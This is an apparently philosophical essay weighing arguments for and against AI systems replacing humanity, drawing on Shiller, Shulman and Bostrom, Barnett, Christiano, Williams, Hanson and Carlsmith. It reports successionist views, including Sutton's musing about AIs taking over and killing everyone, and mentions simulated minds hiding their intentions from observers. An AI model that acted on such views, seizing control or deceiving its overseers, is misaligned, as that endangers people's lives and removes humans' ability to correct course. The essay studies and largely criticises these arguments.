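A guess about machine feelings can easily outweigh everything else in the appraisal. The sample proposal, with its 10% risk of extinction, passes if the machines' welfare is worth a little over 5% of the human baseline. If the machines suffer, and their welfare is negative by about the same amount, the proposal fails even with no risk of extinction.

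However, the proposal should get credit only for machine welfare that the alternatives lack. AI under human direction would also involve a great many machines, and if they would be just as happy and numerous, $M$ cancels out of the comparison. A defender of replacement therefore has to show that replacing humans would itself increase machine welfare.

### The argument for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that they would. His case for biological replacement has five premises:

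1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so these minds will live much better lives than humans do.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to such minds.
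4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to people now alive, by having fewer children or none.

Shiller concludes that once people can build such minds, they should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and argues mainly for the fourth, starting from Parfit's non-identity problem. He argues that if it is wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving a ruined climate to people who would not otherwise have existed, it must be wrong because we are choosing a lower level of welfare over a higher one, and so we have the same kind of reason to choose the higher level. He compares this to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can select among possible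 children should pick the one likely to have the best life, and he sees no reason to exclude children made of silicon.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely a decent thing to do. He suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. If every couple had one child, the population would halve with each generation, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or 1,000 years, to disappear. Any generation could change its mind. His argument therefore doesn't support a gamble like the sample proposal, which might kill everyone at once without their consent.

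Shiller thinks it would be harder to improve humans, whose bodies and brains nobody designed, than to start from scratch, and improved humans would still need farmland. If struggle gives life its depth, he argues, designers could include whatever hardships make a life better, and evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of hardship.

He also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial minds could vary much more than humans do, and that people could in any case keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a species with a few thousand members is not extinct. If keeping a small population takes almost no resources, his premises support giving machines most of the world's resources, but not the small share that would keep humanity going.

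### Why a machine might gain more from the same resources

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare than a human can from the same resources. The paper calls a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary".

The simplest advantage of digital minds is that they would take fewer resources to keep alive. In one hypothetical example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Software is also quick to copy, so a few such minds could become billions well within a human lifetime.

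Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to those chances. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Human pleasures also fade with repetition. An engineer could remove these limits and design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torture and didn't fade.

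Other advantages depend on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, engineers could build minds that want very little, such as only that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would be perfectly satisfied with almost no resources, and many people would take that as a reason to reject this theory of welfare. If welfare includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, machines might have more of those too. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the stranger examples, because being cheap to copy and maintain is an advantage on almost any theory that gives machines moral standing.

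An appraiser can't simply multiply the machines' advantages together. A mind that runs a thousand times faster has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, but it also needs roughly a thousand times as much hardware. Speed therefore lets one machine benefit from great wealth, but doesn't by itself produce more experience per unit of computing.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* also objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual but include ease of copying among the ways to create one. A thousand machines might together gain more from a loaf of bread's worth of energy than a starving person would, even if each machine gained very little. Someone who adds up welfare would give the energy to the machines, while someone who puts the individual with the most at stake first would feed the person.

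Comparing welfare between such different minds also requires a common scale, and none exists. A person's choices can show that they prefer tea to coffee, but not how strong that preference is compared with someone else's. Shulman and Bostrom note that giving every set of preferences equal weight could make a digital thermostat count as much as a person. The value of $M$ in the table above therefore depends on a judgment that has no experimental evidence behind it yet.

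Even people who aren't utilitarians would face difficult choices. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million people a basic income of £10,000 a year, and 990 million digital minds then become entitled to it too. If the total budget stays the same, each recipient gets £100, which might keep a digital mind running but would leave a human to starve. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that people would have to restrict how fast digital minds multiply, favour humans over them, or both.

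Restricting machines from copying themselves need not be unfair. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit the practice or require parents to set aside money to support each child. Someone who made a thousand copies of himself before an election might have to share one vote with them.

### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions of a future machine economy: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, and 99.99% for super-beneficiaries with 0.01% for humans. They argue that the third does extremely well by the standards of both total welfare and human interests.

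Suppose the machine economy is a million times larger than today's and the number of humans stays the same. The table below uses Jones's formulas, in which a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 and death is worth 0.

| Division | Human consumption (today = 1) | Value of a human year, γ = 2 | Value of a human year, γ = 1 | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 1,000,000 | 7.00 | 19.8 | 0 |
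| 0.01% to humans | 100 | 6.99 | 10.6 | 99.99% |
| All to machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might consider the compromise at least 90% as good as having everything. With a γ of 2, it is 99.9% as good, even though humans give up 99.99% of the wealth. With a γ of 1, it is only 54% as good, and humans would need about 14% of the wealth to reach 90%. In both cases, the compromise still leaves people far better off than today.

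The compromise is also better for both sides than fighting over all the resources. If each side had an even chance of winning everything, humans could expect 3.5 with a γ of 2, and machines could expect half the resources. The compromise gives humans 6.99 and machines 99.99% of the resources, roughly double what each could expect from fighting.

The same reasoning helps someone unsure which moral view is right. Moving from the compromise to human extinction gains 0.01% if only total welfare matters, and loses nearly everything if human lives have a special claim. If we score each view's best outcome as 100, extinction is the better choice only for someone more than 99.99% sure that only total welfare matters. A committed utilitarian could object to this scoring, because 0.01% of such an economy is still a hundred times everything people have today, but should at least be very confident that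 only total welfare matters.

Giving people a fixed percentage of total consumption can be dangerous while the economy is small. In the sample proposal, total consumption is only 17 times today's after thirty years, and 0.01% of that would leave people with less than a five-hundredth of what they have now. They would need about a tenth of the total to match the baseline. A sensible bargain would therefore guarantee people a minimum income and give them a small percentage of the growth after that.

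Humans with 0.01% of the wealth would also have little power to enforce the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to pass this wish on to the minds they design.

Designing someone to accept a smaller claim is morally awkward, and few people would approve of engineering human children that way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default and must give a new mind *some* preferences. A mild wish to protect humans also need not cause the inner conflict it might cause in an engineered child. But Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely challenging to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them.

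### Is the usual case for delay utilitarian?

Utilitarians often defend delaying AI by arguing that extinction would also prevent all later generations. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI, because a big enough asteroid would leave no civilization, while machines that killed everyone might build one of their own.

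Suppose a future in which humans survive is worth a million units. Lowering the risk of extinction from an asteroid by one percentage point then adds 10,000 units on average. If machines would create a future worth 900,000 units without us, lowering the risk of extinction from AI by the same amount adds only 1,000. If their future would be worth as much as ours, the only benefit is saving the people the machines would have killed.

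Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species that supporters of delay seldom state. He allows that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that the machines would feel nothing or would suffer, but he thinks supporters rarely do. He also thinks that killing everyone alive would be a moral disaster, whatever came afterwards.

Like Bostrom, he also counts the people who would die during a delay. He considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and estimates that about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during it. But this treats every death over the ten years as a result of the pause, including deaths from accidents and from diseases that AI might have taken decades to cure. The pause itself could cause far fewer deaths.

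One reply is that human generations share genes and an upbringing, so people can expect to have much more in common with their great-grandchildren than with machines. Barnett answers that developers train AIs on human writing, so the AIs' goals won't be random. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he blames much of the pessimism on the stereotype of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He thinks we should suspend judgment about whether a machine civilization would be better or worse than ours, because nobody knows what machines will want.

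However, ignorance does not make the two equally likely. *Losing the Future*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a universe run by machines will probably not be happy unless the machines want happiness for its own sake. Happy minds are one of a huge number of things a machine could use energy for. Training on human writing may make machines more likely to want happiness, but a system can learn to describe happiness well without wanting to create any. Barnett is right that utilitarians need an argument for expecting machine civilization to be worth less, and this is a fairly strong one.

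### Which machines would make good successors?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI would be morally valuable even if it was not trying to do what people want. He thought very few people had worked on the question and guessed that it might be the most important one in moral philosophy at the time.

To show that such an AI could exist, Christiano imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. The simulation's creators would then show the simulated people the real world and hand it over to them, but only if tests showed that these people were "nice", meaning roughly that in our position they would do the same for others rather than risk extinction. He appealed to the golden rule, since people who lived in such a simulation would want their creators to let them out.

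The tests would be difficult. Readers pointed out that we understand very little about how alien societies behave, and that the simulated people might realize someone was watching and hide their intentions. Predicting what they would do with real power could be as hard as building a trustworthy AI directly.

Christiano also argued that what a successor wants matters far more than how it feels. A machine with alien goals might happen to create a few beings with valuable experiences, but nobody would be trying to create more of them. One reader suggested that any successor we would be glad to have must be aligned in the sense of sharing our deeper values. If so, a good successor needs nearly as much careful design as an obedient machine, and people shouldn't expect to get one by accident.

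Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He contrasts two stories about the future. In one, robots with recognizable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases every record of human history. He would find it easier to accept successors that met four conditions:

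- They are conscious.
- They are separate individuals, not parts of a single hive mind.
- They care about art, science and philosophy, and are curious about more than what their work requires.
- They do not take over by force.

The last condition matters even when successors meet all the others. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than we are and presumably just as conscious, on its way to kill humanity and take the Earth. He thinks practically everyone would still want humans to defend themselves, because the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property. By attacking, they would also show that they were less superior than they believed.

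Alexander doubts that people could avoid the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects human-machine combinations in general to fall behind machines alone before a real merger is technologically possible.

These conditions are much stricter than Shiller's claim that machines *could* live better lives. A company whose machines met them all could still lose the market to a competitor whose machines met none.

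### Machines that feel nothing

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how that might happen. In one scenario, uploaded minds compete for work. An upload that hands its arithmetic and planning to standard software modules may do the job more cheaply than one that thinks everything through itself. As competition pushes every upload to replace more and more of its mind, the economy may eventually become efficient but have nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, minds that work all the time displace those that also play, make friends or enjoy music.

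If either scenario is right, good design at the start is not enough. Shiller's successors would have to stay happy through many generations of redesign, even if happiness made them less productive. Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change what competition rewards. That would require governing machines much more firmly than markets govern companies today.

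Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a machine better at its job. *Digital Minds* says conscious designs may have little or no commercial value, but notes that some influential researchers deliberately copy features associated with consciousness. One such feature is a "global workspace", which shares information among the specialized parts of a system. If it makes AI more capable, companies may create conscious machines without meaning to.

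Consciousness would not settle how much a machine's life was worth either. An interview by Qureshi and Wiblin describes an organism fixed to the sea floor that has no thoughts or emotions and whose only experience is an occasional faint impression of brightness. The guest's intuition is that what happens to this creature might not matter morally. Machines with experiences like that could add nothing to $M$ even if they outnumbered humans a billion to one.

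Barnett would warn against using these doubts as an excuse to discount machines' welfare. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he asks people who treat AIs differently from humans to give a specific ethical reason other than that AIs aren't human. He also argues that a 30% chance that machines feel nothing would not make their future worth less on average than ours, because they might also be more conscious than we are. For example, if machines had a 70% chance of being conscious and would then have twice our welfare, their expected welfare would be 1.4 times ours.

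That sum is correct as an average, but it doesn't show how the risk is spread. If each machine separately had a 30% chance of being unconscious, about seven in ten would be conscious and civilization would be somewhat less happy. But machines built on the same principles would probably all be conscious or all be unconscious, so replacing humanity would carry a 30% chance of ending all human and machine experience for good. Keeping some humans alive would protect against that at little sacrifice and give later generations time to learn more about machine consciousness.

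Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether machines were conscious. But he warns that anyone who rejects replacement only for this reason could lose the argument if the science of consciousness improved.

### Creating a happy being and ending a life

Even happy machines might not make up for dead humans. Suppose someone kills a person who has 40 good years ahead of them and uses that person's resources to run a machine for 80 equally good years. The total number of good years rises by 40. But the person who died has lost 40 years and gained nothing, while nobody would have been deprived of anything if the machine had never been built.

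Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this strict person-affecting view, we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, however blissful their lives would be, and good reason not to create them if they would harm people alive now. Shulman and Bostrom think a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight, would appeal to more people.

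Extra weight alone may not protect anyone, though. If each year of an existing person's life counts three times as much as a machine's, killing the person loses 120 units of welfare and gains only 80. But the gain would exceed the loss if the machine lived for 200 years, and super-beneficiaries could live far longer than that. Only a rule that forbids killing no matter how much welfare it would produce gives people reliable protection. Many people who aren't utilitarians already accept such a rule.

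Shiller's proposal does not break that rule, since in his version people stop having children. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects even this, on the grounds that nobody would sterilize their own family, let alone kill them, to make room for smarter and kinder strangers. The comparison is unfair to Shiller, who wants people to choose freely. But it does show that the extinction he proposes may do more harm than he assumes, because many people want grandchildren and would feel the lack of them for the rest of their lives. The same post accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next.

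People can also have artificial offspring without dying out. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because people's lives gain meaning when lives like theirs continue after they die. His argument does not require humans to disappear. A defender of extinction could point out that every acre humans keep reduces machine happiness, but if humans can flourish on a ten-thousandth of the resources, the loss is only about a ten-thousandth of the total.

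### Who wants successors now

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes meetings about a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself".

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended another of Faggella's meetings, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If machines could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let them? A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

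Faggella's argument depends on the machines being conscious, because unconscious machines would put the flame out. The researcher's argument doesn't depend on this, which makes it weaker. A library also preserves human writing, but few people would accept their own deaths because the library would survive.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York meeting, but attending doesn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former congressman who spoke there, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Samuel considers the movement increasingly influential. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a Wall Street Journal essay that calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Neither article establishes how many people in the industry hold these views.

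Some advocates would accept much more than Shiller does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AIs refused to cooperate, took over and killed everyone. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes him as calling it "really kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last for ever. Sutton is right that humans displaced earlier species, but that is no reason to welcome a massacre. His scenario fails Alexander's condition about force, and Shiller's argument would not support it either.

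Musk's views are harder to establish. In 2014, he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. By his post of October 2026, he counted spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for such a bootloader. In reactions that Torres reproduces, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that Musk had claimed people were building a "successor species". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported instead that he had recast his old warning while continuing to highlight the risks of AI.

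Musk's tone has changed since 2014, but that doesn't show that he wants humans to die out. Machines could spread to other stars while people stayed on Earth, as in Moravec's scenario. Musk was also replying to a post about his early use of the abbreviation "SI" for superintelligence, so his reply is weak evidence of a considered position on extinction.

David Shapiro once believed that humans were a stepping stone to machine life. He now disagrees but still takes the idea seriously, and in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) he grants that no law of science or engineering keeps humans superior to machines. That seems right about ability, but greater ability does not imply a better life. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, yet there is no good evidence that any of them enjoys playing.

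## Objections from species pride and human continuity

Suppose that machines would be conscious, kind and much happier than people, and that they would take nothing by force. Many people would still refuse to make way for them, and an appraiser who only adds up welfare has nowhere to enter that refusal. It can rest on any of four objections:

1. *Pride*: humans are the most capable beings on Earth and should stay that way.
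2. *Loyalty*: humans should favour their own kind, whatever its rank.
3. *Continuity*: humanity is valuable in itself, so its survival matters apart from the welfare of its members.
4. *Meaning*: the lives of the last people would lose much of their point if nobody came after them.

People often don't distinguish between these objections. Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a press report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human, which fits all four objections. But the objections apply to different events. Economic replacement would end human pre-eminence and leave everyone alive, so it would hurt pride without threatening continuity. A plague that killed everyone would end human continuity but wouldn't hurt pride, since nobody would have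 overtaken us.

### Pride in being first

The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* rejects the machines' benefits out of horror at being surpassed. That horror need not be vanity, since people want to bring good things about as well as receive them. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem wants a proof and wants to be the one who finds it. If machines made every discovery and settled every important question, people could be rich and healthy and still have lost something they cared about.

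Renaissance writers took species pride further than this. The philosopher Bernard Williams recounts in *The Human Prejudice* that they put humans at the centre of the universe and saw God's choice to become human as a sign of humanity's high rank. He thinks this idea of absolute importance is dead or dying. He is equally critical of people who feel crushed by the size of the universe, because he thinks they imagine that humans have failed a cosmic test that doesn't exist. If he is right, people can still mind being overtaken by machines, but they can't object that it upsets the proper order of things.

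Being first can mean being the ablest or being in charge. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", software emulations of human brains, in which humans live comfortably on their investments. Hanson calls these humans marginalized. Caplan objected on Econlib that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ever ran a company.

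Caplan moves too quickly from owning to ruling, since owners depend on whoever enforces their claims. But he is right that people can be outclassed without being powerless. Control is most of what is worth defending in pride, and an appraiser can assess it directly by asking whether people can still change course. The rest is the hurt of being second best, which chess players seem to live with quite well.

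### Loyalty to one's own kind

Williams defends an attachment to our species similar to parents' love for their children, which doesn't depend on thinking them the best children in the world. He argues that humans matter more *to us*, and that this is enough to justify the attachment. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help because they are people, without first checking how rational or self-aware they are.

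Critics call the preference for humans "speciesism" and compare it to racism. They argue that being human is no more a reason to rescue somebody first than being white is. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves seldom cited race alone. They also made false claims, for example that black people were less intelligent. People who favour humans usually offer no further claim, because they already treat being human as a reason. He concedes that this difference doesn't prove the preference innocent. A critic could say that it only shows how deep the prejudice is.

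He also points out that other animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. But a white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced.

This reply is much weaker when the outsiders are machines, because machines can argue back. Williams saw this problem in the case of intelligent aliens. He wrote that anyone who thought it was just a matter of how "we" should treat "them" would have seriously underestimated it. A machine that could ask why its suffering counted for less than ours would be in a position much closer to an oppressed human group's than to a cow's.

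Williams's main argument is a story about such aliens. They are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks everyone understands that banner, and he takes this to show that people already have an ethical idea of loyalty to the species. He then supposes that the aliens conclude, fairly and after long study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" A person who has given up species loyalty might have to agree with the aliens.

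Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, answered that he would be on "the side that does what is right". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but quotes Singer's reply and admires its candour. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, but Grau objects that this drops the moral question instead of answering it.

Alexander's answer about the alien fleet works better than Savulescu's because the attackers would be violating rights, which victims of any species could have. Resisting murder therefore doesn't require species loyalty. The real test of species loyalty is a case without murder, such as Shiller's proposal that people freely have fewer children until none are left. If everyone consents and the machines are happier, anyone who still objects has to appeal to loyalty, continuity or meaning.

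Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and argues that we probably wouldn't mind much, so species can't be what we care about. Grau replies that "human" in ordinary moral talk means something like "one of us", not a genetic code, and that the silicon neighbours would still be one of us. The reply works, but it makes loyalty a much weaker objection to replacement. If silicon neighbours are one of us because they live as we do, machines that shared enough of our life might be too.

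Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint. Utilitarians often picture an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams says that anyone who actually did this would find it unendurable and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answers that the ideal observer would count happiness too. Grau doubts that any amount of happiness would console someone who felt all that pain. Singer's position is stronger, because an observer can weigh suffering without feeling it, just as a health minister can compare two diseases without having either.

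The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make the simpler objection that people who think humans are *not* more important are also judging from a human point of view, so denying that there is a cosmic point of view doesn't settle the dispute. People still need to work out which loyalties are acceptable, and Williams says little about that.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that nobody could easily justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she objects that successionists want her to ignore this. One reader replied that he also had an inborn urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. His example shows that we should examine an instinct before acting on it. But most people who examine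 their love for their family keep it, unlike most who examine their vengefulness.

In reply to another reader, Panickssery agreed that her preference gives others no reason to prefer *her* family, but she expects that most people still want the species to exist. She is probably right. An appraiser should therefore count this loyalty as part of what people want, though it doesn't make machines worth less.

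Some writers treat the conflict with impartiality as a reason to reconsider impartiality. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns that "species impartiality" could lead utilitarians to recommend replacing humans with AIs. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* argues only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves much lower priority. Readers can accept that result or take it as proof that the principles are wrong. Both responses are legitimate, but people who reject the principles should say which other conclusions they give up, such as those about animals.

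### The value of humanity's going on

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct. As Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the important difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. One explanation of why this matters is that many more happy lives could follow. Machines could live those happy lives too, so people who object to replacing humans need another explanation.

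The philosopher Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake, much as a great work of art or a natural wonder does. On his view, the right response to such value is to preserve the thing that has it. We have reason to keep tigers from dying out, for example, but not to produce as many tigers as possible. Frick can therefore say that extinction would be a terrible loss without implying that people should have as many children as they can.

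Tigers also show why a better replacement might not make up for the loss. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things in general, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a city could pull down its medieval cathedral and build a slightly more beautiful one. If only the amount of beauty mattered, the city should do it. Cohen thinks that people can value the cathedral as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relationship to it, and that neither kind of value passes to the new building.

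A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Cohen's bias toward existing things as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify replacement. Cohen doesn't say how large, which an appraiser would need to know. It is also unclear what makes existing things special. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations and prefers one that he calls "object-affecting", by analogy with the person-affecting view. Roughly, a valuable thing loses something if it is destroyed, but loses nothing if nobody ever makes it.

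Cohen's bias also favours whatever exists at the time. That means humans until someone builds conscious machines, but once a machine civilization exists, the bias would favour keeping it too, even if humans could make better use of the resources. Cohen's argument is therefore more helpful for deciding whether to start replacing humans than for making the case to reverse a replacement that has already begun.

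Other philosophers hold that human extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls these "equivalence views", as opposed to "further-loss views" like Frick's, which count the end of humanity as a separate loss. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, which judges an act by the objections that individuals could reasonably raise to it. She lists four possible reasons against extinction: fewer people are born, civilization disappears, existing people suffer or die, and existing people are traumatized. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist can't object to anything and civilization isn't a person.

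This is a serious challenge to Frick. Still, many people would think something had gone wrong if the last human died peacefully after a long life and left every library and temple standing, and a contractualist has to explain that reaction away.

### Lives that need a future

The trauma on Finneron-Burns's list may be larger than it sounds. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* summarizes his two thought experiments. In one, you live out your normal life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. In the other, humanity faces extinction because nobody can have children.

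Neither scenario shortens your own life, yet Scheffler expects people would lose interest in much of what they now do. Someone doing medical research that will take fifty years to pay off would have no reason to continue it. Political reform and better bridges would lose their point too, and perhaps even art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex. He borrows the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2019), people in the childless world become listless and depressed.

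Scheffler argues that people fear their own deaths, but most manage to lead full lives knowing that they will die. They might not if they knew that everyone else would disappear as well. In that sense, he concludes in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own does.

The evidence for Scheffler's view is a novel and readers' guesses about how they would react. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted these guesses and argued that people would go on valuing comfort, pleasure and whatever else they value for its own sake. Frankfurt is probably right about music and dinner, and Scheffler is probably right that people would care less about cancer research.

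Whether machines could take the place of the people who come after us depends on the project. A mathematician might be glad to leave an unfinished proof to a machine that cared about it, but a cancer researcher could not be glad to leave her work to machines, since they don't get cancer. The MIT handout describes Scheffler's idea that people who take part in a tradition see themselves as "custodians" of its values. A priest or a folk singer might accept machine heirs only if the machines really worshipped or sang.

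The objection from meaning is also the one that depends most on timing. People already know that the species won't last for ever, and hardly anyone loses motivation because of it. If the sample gamble fails at once, nobody survives to find life pointless. But in Shiller's gradual extinction, the burden falls mostly on the last few generations. Handfield argues that those people's attachments and projects will provide the main reasons to prolong the species. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

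### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks most of these objections wrongly assume that human descendants would carry on what we value and machines would not. He gives three arguments for this view.

The argument about inheritance starts from a broad definition of genes, which his Quillette essay gives as whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Because people are now giving AIs their culture, he concludes that AIs will pass on our genes and be our "mind children". He adds that evolution favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange, so anyone who instinctively wants to fight AIs is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

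He compares this to banning emigration to space because people living there might one day outnumber the people on Earth and kill them. Before anybody lives in space, both groups are only possible descendants, and he sees no evolutionary reason to favor either one.

The argument about drift is that human descendants would not keep our values either, because competition and technology would change people beyond recognition even in a world without AI.

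Hanson's remaining argument is that AI triggers fear because people evolved to distrust strange and powerful outsiders. He believes that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from differences in how strongly people see AIs as "other."

Caplan rejects the first two arguments. He takes "descendants" to mean biological humans, and believes almost everyone else does too. He also thinks human nature is largely constant. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as those in modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians at least as easy to follow as modern ones. This is good evidence that human emotions have been stable for two thousand years in unmodified bodies, but weaker evidence that they would remain stable in people who could edit their own brains.

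Another weakness of Hanson's appeal to evolution is that natural selection explains why people have certain instincts but doesn't establish what they should want. Even if pupils and readers count as descendants because they carry our culture, few parents would accept losing their children in return for more pupils. Whatever the colonists' ancestry, a ban on emigration to space would be sensible if there were a one-in-ten chance that the first colonists would kill everyone on Earth.

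In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful answer. He first points out that prominent people who worry about AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't object to minds made of silicon. They fear what AIs might do, and some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes murder, it's reasonable, not intolerant, to keep power from him.

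Carlsmith then criticizes Hanson's argument, which depends on AIs being no more likely than future humans to kill people, seize property or create a worthless future. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will design them to fit human jobs and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have human values, and assumes too readily that laws will hold when AIs have most of the hard power.

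For the sake of argument, he accepts Hanson's account of drift and supposes that even without AI, human values would change until our descendants made a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to steer it more, among humans as well as machines, but it would not make a worthless future created by machines acceptable.

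Hanson can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that this proves nothing, because almost everyone is glad to have their own values. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. It makes more sense to ask whether the *Greeks* would be glad. If Aristotle could have learned why slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed, so he can't appeal to the best reason for welcoming the change.

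Carlsmith doesn't think this fully answers Hanson. He is still uneasy about people who want to control the values of everyone who comes later, and thinks others should be too. That unease seems right, since a slaveholding generation that forbade all change in values would have preserved slavery. But people can keep some influence over the future without preventing all change in its values.

Values could also drift much faster among machines. Caplan notes that Hanson's ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of turning on humans, the chance would be around 40% per human year, which implies about a hundred em generations in that year. A hundred human generations would take some 2,500 years, giving people far more time to notice a change in values they disliked.

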